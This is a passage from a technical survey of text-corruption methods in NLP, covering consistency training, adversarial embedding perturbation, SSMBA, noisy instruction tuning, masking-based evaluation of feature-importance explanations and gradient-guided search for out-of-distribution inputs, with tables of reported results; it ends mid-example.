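Gains are much larger when developers have very few labels but plenty of unlabelled text. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019) combines ordinary training on the labelled examples with a consistency penalty, which applies when the model's predictions for an unlabelled example and an altered copy of it differ. Each training step holds the prediction for the original fixed and moves the prediction for the copy towards it.

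The corruption was fairly mild. For sentiment classification, Xie and colleagues translated the text into French and back, with enough randomness to produce varied paraphrases. For topic classification, they used a program that replaced uninformative words and kept those most likely to reveal the topic. The table gives error rates on clean reviews from the same source, without and with consistency training.

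| Starting model | IMDB film reviews, 20 labels | Yelp star ratings, 2,500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 43.3% → 25.2% | 50.8% → 41.4% |
| BERT-base | 18.4% → 5.5% | 41.0% → 33.8% |
| BERT-large | 11.7% → 4.8% | 38.9% → 33.5% |
| BERT-large, further pretrained on the task's own unlabelled text | 6.5% → 4.2% | 32.4% → 32.1% |

With all 25,000 IMDB labels and no consistency training, BERT-large had an error rate of 4.5%, so 20 labels were enough to match it.

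The first three rows overstate the value of corruption, because only the models with consistency training had seen the task's unlabelled reviews. In the last row, where both versions had seen them, consistency training still cut errors on IMDB by about a third but had almost no effect on Yelp. The other datasets show the same pattern. With 20 labels, the further pretrained model's error on Amazon reviews fell from 12.2% to 3.5%, while with 2,500 labels its error on Amazon star ratings fell only from 37.3% to 37.1%.

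Xie and colleagues explain the method with a graph in which each text is a point and a line joins two texts if the program can turn one into the other. If alterations preserve labels, one labelled example fixes the label of every text connected to it, directly or through other texts. A test example remains unlabelled only if its group contains no labelled example. If a random example falls into group i with probability Pᵢ, and there are m labelled examples, the chance of failure is

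Σᵢ Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)ᵐ.

With 20 labeled texts and 100 equally likely groups, the chance that a given group contains no labeled text is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. If a more varied program joins the texts into only ten groups, the chance falls to 0.9²⁰, or 12%. A program that turns positive reviews into negative ones would also join groups, but it would spread the wrong labels.

The theorem assumes that every altered text has a non-zero probability under the natural distribution. Xie and colleagues' own experiment suggests that the method can work without this assumption. They compared back-translation with replacing tokens with random ones from the whole vocabulary. In a model trained from random weights with 2,500 Yelp labels, random replacement lowered the error from 50.8% to 43.4%, and back-translation lowered it to 41.4%. The unrealistic corruption therefore achieved almost four fifths of the gain from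 back-translation. It is unclear whether it would do as well with a pretrained model.

### Perturbing the word vectors

Instead of changing the words, developers can add noise to their embeddings, the vectors in which the model receives them. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) chose the noise to do as much harm as possible within a size limit. Writing X for the vectors of a text, δ for the perturbation and ε for its maximum length, the training problem is

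minimise over the model's weights: average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(X + δ), y) ].

An exact solution to the inner maximisation is out of reach for a neural network, so researchers approximate it. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, take several small steps:

1. Start with a small random δ.
2. Compute the loss at X + δ and its gradient g with respect to δ. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
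3. Move δ a distance α in that direction, replacing it with δ + αg/‖g‖.
4. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few times.
6. Update the model's weights to reduce the loss, averaged over the perturbed versions met along the way.

Miyato and colleagues take a single step of length ε from the original vectors. They also developed virtual adversarial training, a version that needs no labels and searches for the perturbation δ that changes the model's prediction most. At δ = 0 the prediction is unchanged and the gradient is zero, so the search has to start from a small random displacement.

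The effect of a perturbation on a linear classifier depends on its direction as well as its length. Suppose the classifier's weights form a vector of length 5 and it gives a review log-odds of 3, or a 95% chance of being positive. A perturbation of length 0.5 in the worst direction lowers the log-odds by 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, which reduces the probability to 62%. The average IMDB review in Miyato and colleagues' experiment has 239 words, each represented by 256 numbers, for a total of about 61,000 numbers. A random perturbation of the same length would typically change the log-odds by only 2.5/√61,000, or about 0.01.

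Their experiments support this. A recurrent network pretrained on IMDB reviews misclassified 7.39% of the test set after ordinary training and 5.91% after virtual adversarial training. Random perturbations helped less than adversarial ones in every comparison.

*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) applied a similar penalty to pretrained transformers, using one step and limiting the change in each number to 0.00001. With changes that small, the penalty acts on the slope of the model's output, much as random noise does in Bishop's theorem, but in the direction where the slope is steepest. A second component limits how much each update can change the model's predictions.

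The next table shows scores with and without the two methods on seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Most scores are accuracies, but those for CoLA and STS-B are correlations multiplied by 100.

| Task | Training examples | BERT-base, SMART | RoBERTa-large, FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC, recognising paraphrases | 3,700 | 84.1 → 87.7 | 90.7 → 91.4 |
| STS-B, rating similarity | 7,000 | 89.2 → 90.0 | 92.2 → 92.7 |
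| CoLA, judging grammar | 8,500 | 54.7 → 59.1 | 67.6 → 71.1 |
| SST-2, film sentiment | 67,000 | 92.9 → 93.0 | 96.6 → 96.8 |
| QNLI, matching questions to answers | 108,000 | 91.1 → 91.7 | 94.7 → 95.0 |
| QQP, duplicate questions | 364,000 | 90.9 → 91.5 | 92.2 → 92.6 |
| MNLI, whether one sentence follows from another | 393,000 | 84.5 → 85.6 | 90.2 → 90.6 |

The largest gains are on small datasets, as they were with random word edits. The results do not show how much of SMART's gain comes from the perturbations rather than its second component. On GLUE's separate test set, FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8, though BERT-base's accuracy on MRPC fell by 1.3 points.

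Zhu and colleagues contrast this with image recognition, where adversarial training can lower accuracy on ordinary pictures by 10 to 15%. Raghunathan and colleagues studied this kind of trade-off. FreeLB's gains are on clean text from the same source as the training data. When Awadalla and colleagues compared question-answering models, FreeLB made no noticeable difference to robustness on text from new sources.

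The vocabulary contains a limited number of vectors, and a perturbed embedding almost always lies between them, so it does not correspond to any text, even misspelled text. Such inputs have zero probability under every distribution of text, yet training on them can improve accuracy on ordinary sentences. Because attackers can change words but presumably not vectors, Miyato and colleagues present their method only as a way to regularise a classifier, not as a defence against attacks.

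Zhu and colleagues call their perturbations strictly more powerful than changes to text because they can produce vectors that match no word. But the perturbations are limited to size ε, so if no other word's vector lies within that distance of the original, they cannot imitate even a single word replacement.

### Three gains that do not go together

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, measured all three kinds of gain for the same fine-tuned BERT models. They trained the models on film reviews from either IMDB or MR, a collection of shorter reviews. They then tested them on other reviews from the same collection, on Yelp business reviews, and on film reviews altered by four attacks that replace words.

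Three of the training methods use word-replacement attacks on the model during training. Two perturb the embeddings. One of these trains the model to give the correct label for the perturbed vectors, and the other penalises it for changing its prediction. The remaining two add paraphrases before training, one using back-translation and the other using SSMBA. The attack columns give the average percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

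| Training method | IMDB accuracy | Yelp accuracy after IMDB | Attacks on IMDB | MR accuracy | Yelp accuracy after MR | Attacks on MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5 | 91.2 | 63.8 | 85.3 | 87.1 | 62.0 |
| SSMBA | 93.5 | 91.2 | 61.0 | 85.2 | 87.7 | 60.3 |
| Back-translation | 93.4 | 91.5 | 41.6 | 85.0 | 87.8 | 56.5 |
| Word attack, A2T | 92.6 | 90.0 | 59.5 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 56.1 |
| Word attack, A2T-MLM | 92.7 | 89.2 | 49.2 | 83.9 | 81.8 | 57.2 |
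| Word attack, BERT-Attack | 92.6 | 90.0 | 52.6 | 84.6 | 80.4 | 56.1 |
| Embeddings, consistency penalty | 93.2 | 92.1 | 71.4 | 86.5 | 81.8 | 61.5 |
| Embeddings, correct label | 93.8 | 92.1 | 66.2 | 86.6 | 88.2 | 60.5 |

Training models to predict the correct label from perturbed embeddings was the only method that raised accuracy in all four tests on clean text. It gave almost no protection against attacks, and on IMDB the attacks succeeded slightly more often than after ordinary training. This fits the objection that small changes to embeddings do not imitate word replacements. Training on word attacks made attacks succeed less often but lowered accuracy on every kind of clean text.

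A gain on one source of clean text may not carry over to another. For models trained on MR, the consistency penalty on embeddings raised accuracy on MR by 1.2 points but lowered it on Yelp by 5.3. Back-translation made attacks on IMDB reviews much less successful without improving accuracy on clean ones. The paper does not report how much the results vary between training runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be due to chance.

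Altinisik and colleagues suggest that training on word attacks hurts because some replacements change the correct label, but the training data keeps the old one. Dyrmishi and colleagues also found this problem. Text attacks are also slow to generate. Fine-tuning on IMDB took 79 minutes without them, about 160 with the embedding methods, and about 1,500 with text attacks.

### Corrupting a sentence and rebuilding it

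Ng and colleagues' method, SSMBA, corrupts a sentence but does not train on the corrupted version. It works in four steps:

1. A program selects a share of the tokens. It masks 80% of them, replaces 10% with random tokens and leaves 10% unchanged.
2. A masked language model, which has learned to fill in missing words from context, rebuilds the sentence. For English, this was RoBERTa.
3. The new sentence keeps the original label or gets one from a classifier trained on the original data.
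4. The developer trains a new model on the original sentences and five rebuilt versions of each.

Like Nguyen and Luu, Ng and colleagues assume that natural texts lie on a manifold. Corruption moves a sentence off the manifold, and the masked language model brings it back to a different point nearby. The table shows scores without and with the method, in BLEU for translation and accuracy for the other tasks.

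| Task and model | Same source | New source |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, recurrent network | 70.16 → 70.96 | 66.17 → 67.31 |
| Reviews, convolutional network | 71.68 → 72.11 | 67.63 → 68.33 |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | 84.29 → 85.71 | 80.61 → 82.44 |
| ANLI, RoBERTa | 42.54 → 48.46 | 43.80 → 43.80 |
| German–English talks, transformer | 34.70 → 36.10 | not tested |
| German–English medical text, transformer | 56.99 → 54.88 | 10.24 → 10.65 |
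| German–Romansh, transformer | 51.53 → 51.97 | 12.23 → 14.67 |

On the medical test set, the method lost 2.1 BLEU points and random token replacement lost 1.5, although random token replacement gained 0.6 on the talks. The drop on medical text shows that what counts as "natural" depends on the distribution. A model that rebuilds a damaged sentence from a medical text draws on what it has learned about German in general, so the result may be good German but less typical of medical writing.

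The two review networks may have improved because they had no pretraining and the rebuilt sentences gave them some access to what RoBERTa had learned. This cannot fully explain the results on MNLI, where the model being trained was itself a RoBERTa. In Altinisik and colleagues' experiment, however, SSMBA did not improve a pretrained BERT's accuracy on film reviews.

Another part of the gain may come from the new labels. In tests on reviews of one category of clothing, masking and replacing 45% of the tokens worked best, but the method still beat ordinary training at 95%. A sentence rebuilt from so little can have a completely different meaning, and in this test a classifier labeled the new version. At that level, the method resembles ordinary self-training on machine-written text, and corruption mainly adds variety. When the classifier was accurate enough, labels that kept its uncertainty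 worked better than the original labels.

Ng and colleagues did not train on the corrupted sentences without rebuilding them, so their results do not show how much returning to natural text helped. Easy data augmentation, which leaves its random edits in place, lowered accuracy on the same reviews. This suggests that rebuilding may help, but the two methods also differ in their edits and labels.

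### Noise in instruction tuning

In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) extended these ideas to larger models, fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 on about 123,000 instruction-response pairs. They varied the share of corrupted instructions from none to all, split equally among six kinds of corruption: deleting common function words, deleting any words, shuffling words, replacing words, inserting words, and adding typos. They left the responses intact.

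The first three columns of scores below are for the 8-billion-parameter Llama on clean tests of general knowledge (MMLU), difficult reasoning (BBH) and arithmetic (GSM8K). The last column is for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen on BBH with every test instruction corrupted.

| Tuning instructions corrupted | Llama, clean MMLU | Llama, clean BBH | Llama, clean GSM8K | Qwen, corrupted BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
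| Before tuning | 65.8 | 64.5 | 56.3 | 54.9 |
| 0% | 65.8 | 63.0 | 58.4 | 50.6 |
| 25% | 65.9 | 66.0 | 58.5 | 52.4 |
| 50% | 65.9 | 62.7 | 58.2 | 54.8 |
| 75% | 65.7 | 62.9 | 57.4 | 54.7 |
| 100% | 66.0 | 66.2 | 58.4 | 53.8 |

Training on noisy instructions made almost no difference to MMLU or GSM8K scores on clean text. Llama's BBH score was about three points higher with 25% or 100% of the instructions corrupted, but not with 50% or 75%. A real benefit would be unlikely to disappear and return as the noise increased, so the gain is probably due to chance variation between training runs. Alajrami and colleagues conclude more favourably that noisy instructions can sometimes improve performance.

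On corrupted BBH, tuning Qwen on clean instructions lowered its score by more than four points, while tuning with half of the instructions corrupted left the score where it was before tuning. The noise seems to have prevented a loss of robustness during tuning, which fits the earlier evidence that instruction tuning can make models more vulnerable to typos. Llama's score on the same test instead rose from 55.0 to 56.5 with clean tuning and stayed between 56.3 and 56.8 at every level of noise.

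The scores on corrupted arithmetic problems are hard to interpret. The untuned Qwen's accuracy fell from 79.9% to 12.5% when 25% of the test instructions were corrupted, but only to 42.7% when all of them were. More corruption should not make the problems easier, so something else probably affected these scores.

Deleting a quarter of the words in an instruction does little harm in training, partly because the rest of the example can make up for much of the loss. If an instruction has lost the word "summarise" but comes with a long passage and a short summary, the model can still infer the task. The pretrained model could also do most of these tasks already, and Alajrami and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added parameters, in a single pass through the data.

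### Noise in pretraining

Chen and colleagues found that random noise in pretraining helped when the model repeated a small dataset many times. Ru and colleagues found that models did slightly worse on clean text when gibberish replaced useful pretraining data. Most other recent work treats noise as a problem to contain.

*An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) inserts random tokens into part of the text used to pretrain Llama 4 and measures how often training diverges, meaning that the loss climbs instead of falling. When the noise was drawn from only five different tokens, training diverged about equally often whether those tokens were common or rare in the clean text. This noise is mixed into the documents themselves, whereas the noise in Chen and colleagues' experiment affected only the input.

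*Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) tries to protect models from such noise by training them on artificial sequences, such as interleaved sets of matching brackets, before any natural text. The experiments use models with 160 million and 1 billion parameters, evaluated mainly by their loss on clean text. They cover both artificial noise and real web pages from FineWeb that another model labeled as noisy. The reported benefit comes from training on the artificial sequences, which look nothing like natural language, rather than from training on the noise.

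## Text with words removed or masked

Researchers also corrupt text to explain a model's decisions. A feature importance method gives each word in an input a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. To compute or check these scores, researchers commonly delete or mask words and measure how the model's confidence changes. If removing "terrible" makes a classifier much less sure that a review is negative, they count the word as important.

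This conclusion is safe only if the classifier handles incomplete text sensibly. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the same assumption can fail badly for images. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A model that classified 76.68% of intact photographs correctly got only 0.5% of the damaged ones right. A new model of the same design, trained on photographs damaged in the same way, got 63.53% right. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the necessary information, and the first model failed mainly because the pictures were unfamiliar. By these figures, missing information explains about 13 of the 76 percentage points lost. That split is approximate, because retraining can also teach a model to use details that the original ignored.

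Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the pixels ranked as most important from both the training and the test images, then training a new model. They tested the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and deliberately ranked the useless features as most important. Removing the useless features without retraining quickly lowered accuracy, which made the wrong ranking look right. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they began removing the informative features. However, the retrained model is no longer the one whose decisions needed explaining. The method can also miss an important feature if another feature carries the same information.

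### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, wanted to explain the individual decisions of one particular text classifier. They treat an explanation e as a set of words from the input x, and score it with two existing measures. If f is the probability that the model gives to the class it originally predicted, then

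sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only the words in e kept)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x with the words in e removed).

A good explanation has low sufficiency, meaning the model's confidence stays high when the input contains only the explanation's words, and high comprehensiveness, meaning its confidence drops when those words are removed. Hase and colleagues average each measure over explanations containing 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

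The same simple classifier gives "slow" a weight of −1 and "terrible" a weight of −3, and it is 98.2% confident that the earlier sentence, "The waiter was slow and the food was terrible", is negative. If the explanation is "terrible" and removed words contribute nothing to the score, confidence falls to 95.3% with "terrible" alone and to 73.1% without it. These drops give a sufficiency of 2.9 percentage points and a comprehensiveness of 25.1.

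Suppose the classifier needs a mask token in place of each missing word. If the token never occurred in training, its weight is still the random number it started with.

| Weight of the mask token | Sufficiency of "terrible" | Comprehensiveness of "terrible" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 25.1 |
| +0.5 | 71.3 | 36.0 |
| −0.5 | −1.7 | 16.4 |

The classifier treats every real word identically in all three cases, but the explanation looks excellent or terrible depending on a number that training never adjusted. The negative sufficiency in the last row means the model is more confident about the fragment than about the whole sentence.

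### Initialisation and random seed

Hase and colleagues think that the argument from Hooker and colleagues needs strengthening. They say that, for a single trained model, there is no doubt that confidence fell because someone replaced the words. Asking what the model would have predicted if the damaged text had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model has learned from data about which words are evidence for which class. On inputs unlike the training data, the model's predictions depend more on the initial weights, the random seed and the developers' settings. Hase and colleagues call explanations based on these predictions "socially misaligned", because they convey a different kind of information than people expect.

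One example is a BERT model fine-tuned to classify single words by sentiment. To explain a prediction, a researcher replaces the word with BERT's mask token. The input is then always a lone mask, which never appeared in the fine-tuning data. Suppose two training runs produce models that both classify "awful" as negative with 99% confidence, but the first model gives the lone mask a 50% chance of being negative and the second gives it 90%. The importance of "awful", measured by how much masking it lowers the model's confidence, is 49 points in the first model and 9 in the second.

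The example somewhat overstates the problem, because BERT learned to fill in masks during pretraining, so its response to one is not arbitrary. But Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) point out in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that such models are usually pretrained with only 12% or 15% of the tokens masked, while tests of explanations mask up to 100%. Fine-tuning may also erase what the models learned about masks. BERT's pretraining therefore included sentences with one mask, but its fine-tuning did not, and a text made up mostly of masks is unlike the data from either stage. Hase and colleagues leave the influence of the seed and settings on explanations to future work.

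### Five ways to remove a word

Hase and colleagues compared five methods:

| Method | What happens to a removed word |
|---|---|
| Attention mask | It stays in the text, but the model's other positions cannot draw on it |
| Mask token | The mask token takes its place |
| Deletion | It disappears and the text closes up |
| Zero vector | A vector of zeros replaces its embedding |
| Marginalisation | A language model fills the gap with plausible words, and the method averages the predictions |

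Researchers randomly removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens from sentence pairs in SNLI and film reviews in SST-2. For each dataset, they tested ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models that differed only in their random seed. They used accuracy as a stand-in for how familiar the altered text was to the model, reasoning that if every method removes the same tokens, any difference in accuracy must come from what replaces them.

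The attention mask and the mask token did best. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 points for BERT on SNLI and 5.5 points for RoBERTa. Zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token for BERT on SST-2. Filling the gaps with plausible words did worst and was regularly more than ten points behind the best method.

That is surprising, since only marginalisation produces text without visible damage. An uneven comparison may partly explain it. For the other four methods, Hase and colleagues drew ten random sets of tokens to remove from each text and took a majority vote over the ten predictions. Marginalisation was so slow that they used only one set. When 80% of the tokens are removed, a given token has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of surviving at least one of ten removals, but a 20% chance of surviving a single one. The majority vote was therefore based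 on far more of the original text than the single prediction was.

Plausible words can also mislead the classifier. In "The food was ____", a language model may well put "good" where the reviewer wrote "terrible". This gives the classifier false evidence, whereas a mask would only remove evidence. Averaging over many fillings should correct for this if the language model's probabilities are accurate, but Hase and colleagues used only ten samples per text. Accuracy can therefore fall even when the text is ordinary, so it is a poor measure of unfamiliarity when the replacements have meanings of their own.

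A likelihood-based measure gives nearly the opposite ranking. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, replaced the 10% to 50% of tokens that an explanation method rated most important in SST-2 reviews. They flagged a text as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original reviews. The table shows the share flagged for an instruction-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, across three explanation methods.

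| Replacement | Flagged as OOD |
|---|---|
| Unknown-word token | 97–100% |
| Mask token | 93–99% |
| Attention mask | 63–81% |
| Deletion | 20–81% |
| Words chosen by an editing model | 1–11% |

Gemma was trained to predict the next token rather than to fill in masks, so the mask token should be more unusual for it than for BERT. The editing models were also meant to reverse the review's verdict. Their text can be completely fluent and still make a classifier give the wrong label, which is why the two measures give different results.

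For a Gemma model fine-tuned on the reviews, the method flagged at most 2.3% of the texts, whatever the replacement. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuning makes models less sensitive to corruption. But they also cite evidence that fine-tuning erodes the general knowledge of language needed to detect a change of style. The rates may therefore be low because the detector stopped working, rather than because heavily masked text had become familiar to the model.

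### Counterfactual Training

Hase and colleagues add a damaged copy of every example to each training batch to make incomplete text familiar to the model. The copy keeps the original label and a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. They call this form of plain augmentation Counterfactual Training.

Training on text with words removed or masked raised BERT's accuracy on damaged SNLI examples by up to 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between the removal methods tested. Marginalisation was not among those methods. Some of this gain may come from learning to guess labels from very few words rather than just getting used to gaps. Accuracy on intact text fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, with a largest loss of 1.5 points and a tiny gain on one dataset. These figures come from the best of ten training runs, and most of the individual differences are small compared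 with their margins of error.

Hase and colleagues argue that a text can keep its label after the evidence for that label is removed, because the model can learn to give a suitably uncertain answer. If a program replaces "terrible" in "The food was terrible" with a gap, the negative label looks wrong because nothing in the remaining text is negative. But the label is still a fair sample of what the missing word might have implied. If 60% of the reviews that produce this fragment are positive, an ideal model learns to predict a 60% chance that the review is positive.

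This defence works as long as the model can see where words are missing. If a program deletes "not" from "The food was not good" and closes the gap, the result is "The food was good", a real sentence wrongly labelled negative. Putting a mask token in place of "not" avoids this. The same mislabelling occurs when swapped letters turn "order from" into "order form" but the translation stays the same. The defence also assumes enough data for the labels to average out. With a few thousand examples, a large model may instead memorise that a particular fragment was negative.

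Hase and colleagues remove words at random in training, whereas an explanation method picks words for their effect, so its removals can still be unusual for a model trained on random ones. They briefly tried training on real explanations, which can require up to 1,000 times as many runs of the model, and found that these models sometimes scored much like standard ones.

### Parallel Local Search

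Hase and colleagues also looked for better explanations by searching directly for words that score well. Choosing five words out of 25 allows 53,130 combinations, too many to test for every input. Their Parallel Local Search allows 1,000 runs of the model per explanation, divided among ten searches:

1. Fix the number of words to keep, and start each search from a different random set of that size.
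2. Compute the score of each starting set.
3. In each search, propose a new set by exchanging one kept word for one removed word. If any of the ten searches has already tried that set, keep exchanging words until an untried one turns up.
4. Run the model on the new set. Adopt it if it scores better, and otherwise stay with the old one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until each search has used its 100 runs, then return the best set found.

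On short film reviews, where testing every combination was feasible, this method came within 0.01 points of the best possible scores. It was also the only method that consistently beat trying random sets. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear model around each input, did worse than trying random sets on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

The table shows the scores that Parallel Local Search reached with BERT, first after standard training and then after Counterfactual Training.

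| Dataset | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, whether one sentence follows from another | −1.65 → 14.16 | 87.95 → 86.18 |
| SST-2, film reviews | −0.91 → 2.68 | 56.28 → 49.25 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | −1.17 → −3.52 | 72.78 → 47.80 |
| FEVER, checking claims | −2.04 → −3.66 | 37.72 → 24.07 |
| Evidence Inference, medical trials | −20.76 → −20.33 | 56.31 → 38.71 |
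| MultiRC, reading comprehension | −10.17 → −9.77 | 39.95 → 26.96 |

The search looks for words that explain a decision, not for out-of-distribution inputs, but it scored better on standard models than on models given Counterfactual Training. On SNLI, it found fragments that made the standard model slightly more confident, on average, than the complete text did. The smallest of these fragments contain about two words, too few to tell whether one sentence follows from another. Hase and colleagues argue that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find a set of words that pushes confidence very high or very low. They therefore recommend Counterfactual Training even though it makes the scores worse.

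The results for sufficiency are mixed, with improvements on BoolQ and FEVER. Sufficiency changed less on the last four datasets, possibly because the program never removed words from the question or claim, so the damaged inputs kept more of the important words. Comprehensiveness fell on all six datasets, but unfamiliarity may not be the only reason. Counterfactual Training teaches a model to predict the label from whatever words remain, so removing the most important ones should lower its confidence less.

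### Later fixes and objections

Madsen and colleagues masked words in half of the examples in each training batch, using a random masking rate between 0% and 100% for each example. On 16 datasets, this did not lower the accuracy of RoBERTa models on intact text, though training took up to about twice as many passes through the data. When every word was masked, leaving only the length of the text as a clue, models with standard fine-tuning did worse than always guessing the most common class, while models trained on masked text did about as well as that guess.

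They also tested whether masked inputs were in-distribution, and they note that Hase and colleagues had not done this. Their test compares a model's internal vectors for an input with those for a reference set. Masked text consistently passed only after the masked fine-tuning. But they had also randomly masked the reference set, to match the training data. A pass therefore shows that the text resembles other masked text, but not whether it resembles text that people write.

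A model's familiarity with fragments does not make the scores trustworthy either. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes a wrapper that detects whether an input is complete or a fragment and adjusts the model's confidence to improve the score. On film reviews, the wrapper raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89, out of a maximum of 1, without changing the explanations or the predictions on complete reviews. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65. Counterfactual Training would not by itself prevent this, because a model trained on fragments can still recognise them.

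Scores based on retraining can also mislead, at least for images. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the importance maps that explanation methods produce. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet one kind of blur improved the scores in 76 of 81 comparisons. Using a blurred map to choose which pixels to remove takes out connected patches, which are hard to reconstruct from the surrounding pixels. When half of each bird photograph was missing, retrained models were 71% accurate if the missing pixels were scattered and 28% if they formed a single block.

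Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, dispute that retraining is necessary at all. They study missingness bias, the tendency of damaged inputs to push predictions towards particular classes. If a model predicts two classes equally often on clean text but splits 80% to 20% on damaged text, the bias is

0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5) = 0.19.

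Their remedy leaves the model unchanged and applies a linear correction to its output scores. They fit the correction so that the corrected prediction for a damaged input matches the model's prediction for the intact one. In tests that included Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions, the correction often matched or beat retraining on damaged inputs. The bias measure is lenient, since a model that guessed at random in the right proportions would have no bias. However, the correction also improved accuracy on damaged inputs, so it did more than restore the proportions.

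### Ablation in large language models

Most large language models have no mask token from pretraining, so researchers use other tokens instead. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that deleting tokens can shift the distribution, so many implementations substitute a fixed token. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses padding tokens, *DMDIntel* (2026) uses whitespace, and *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces whole sentences with end-of-sequence tokens. Whitespace and end-of-sequence markers are common in training text but rarely appear in the middle of a sentence or question, so the resulting text is still unfamiliar to the model.

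Some researchers use soft masking, which removes each word with a probability that depends on its importance score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this favours methods whose scores are high overall. If one method's scores average 0.7 and another's 0.3, the first keeps 70% of the words and the second 30%, even if both rank the words identically. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising the scores to a power chosen to make the averages equal. This makes the comparison fairer but the input no more natural. Each sample still either keeps a word's embedding or sets it to zero, and zero vectors were among the less successful replacements in experiments by Hase and colleagues.

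*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compares how different language models respond when the same text is removed from BoolQ examples. Agreement between their importance scores was 0.451 when sentences were removed and 0.168 when single words were. How strongly a removal changed a model's internal state was largely consistent across models, but whether the change favoured "yes" or "no" was much less consistent. This pattern could come from accidents of training, as Hase and colleagues would predict, or from real differences in what the models have learned.

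Unchanged confidence is also harder to interpret in large models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model may answer from what it learned in training instead of the supplied text. If it has learned the capital of France, masking "Paris" in a passage may not change its confidence, even if the masked passage is very unlike its training data.

The same problem arises when researchers replace a model's internal activations instead of its words. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that such replacements often produce internal states outside the model's natural distribution. They can activate normally dormant pathways and still produce the expected behaviour, which makes a wrong account of the mechanism look right. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes two existing ways to limit the distortion: taking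 replacement activations from other real inputs, or choosing the values that disturb the model least.

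## Searching for inputs a model treats as out-of-distribution

The experiments so far damage text first and then measure how a model responds. A search starts from the response and looks for text that produces it. The developer chooses an OOD score S, such as perplexity or low confidence, and a set A of allowed texts, then looks for

x* = the text x in A with the highest S(x).

The set A could contain every string of up to 20 tokens, or only the versions of one review with at most two words changed. Even the narrower kind of set is too large to test in full. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a ten-word sentence has about 500,000 versions with one word replaced, 112 billion with two and 15 quadrillion with three. Words are also discrete, so a program can brighten a pixel very slightly to see whether the score rises, but it can't make a similarly small change to a word such as "waiter".

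### Search methods

Researchers use four basic methods:

- Random search makes random changes and keeps the highest-scoring result.
- Greedy search tests every single change, makes the best one and repeats the process. It can miss two changes that only work together.
- Beam search is similar but keeps several of the best versions at each step.
- Gradient-guided search estimates the effect of every possible change at once, then runs the model only on the most promising ones.

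Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, developed the gradient-guided method for text, using the model's loss as the score. Let e_a be the vector of the current word, e_b the vector of a possible replacement, and g the gradient of the score with respect to the vector at that position. Then

change in score ≈ g · (e_b − e_a).

One forward and one backward pass through the model give g for every position.

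The simple classifier from the restaurant example can illustrate one step. It represents each word by a single number, its weight, so e_b − e_a is the difference between two weights. Let the score be the entropy of the prediction, which is 0 when the classifier is certain and 0.69 when it is evenly split between two labels. "The waiter was slow and the food was terrible" has a total weight s of −4, which gives an entropy of 0.09. If p is the probability of a positive review, the gradient is −s × p(1 − p) = 4 × 0.018 × 0.982, or 0.071. Suppose the classifier also gives "wonderful" a weight of +5. The table shows what happens when the search replaces "terrible", whose weight is −3.

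| Replacement | Weight | Estimated rise in entropy | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | −1 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| dire | 0 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| unhurried | +1 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| wonderful | +5 | 0.57 | 0.00 |

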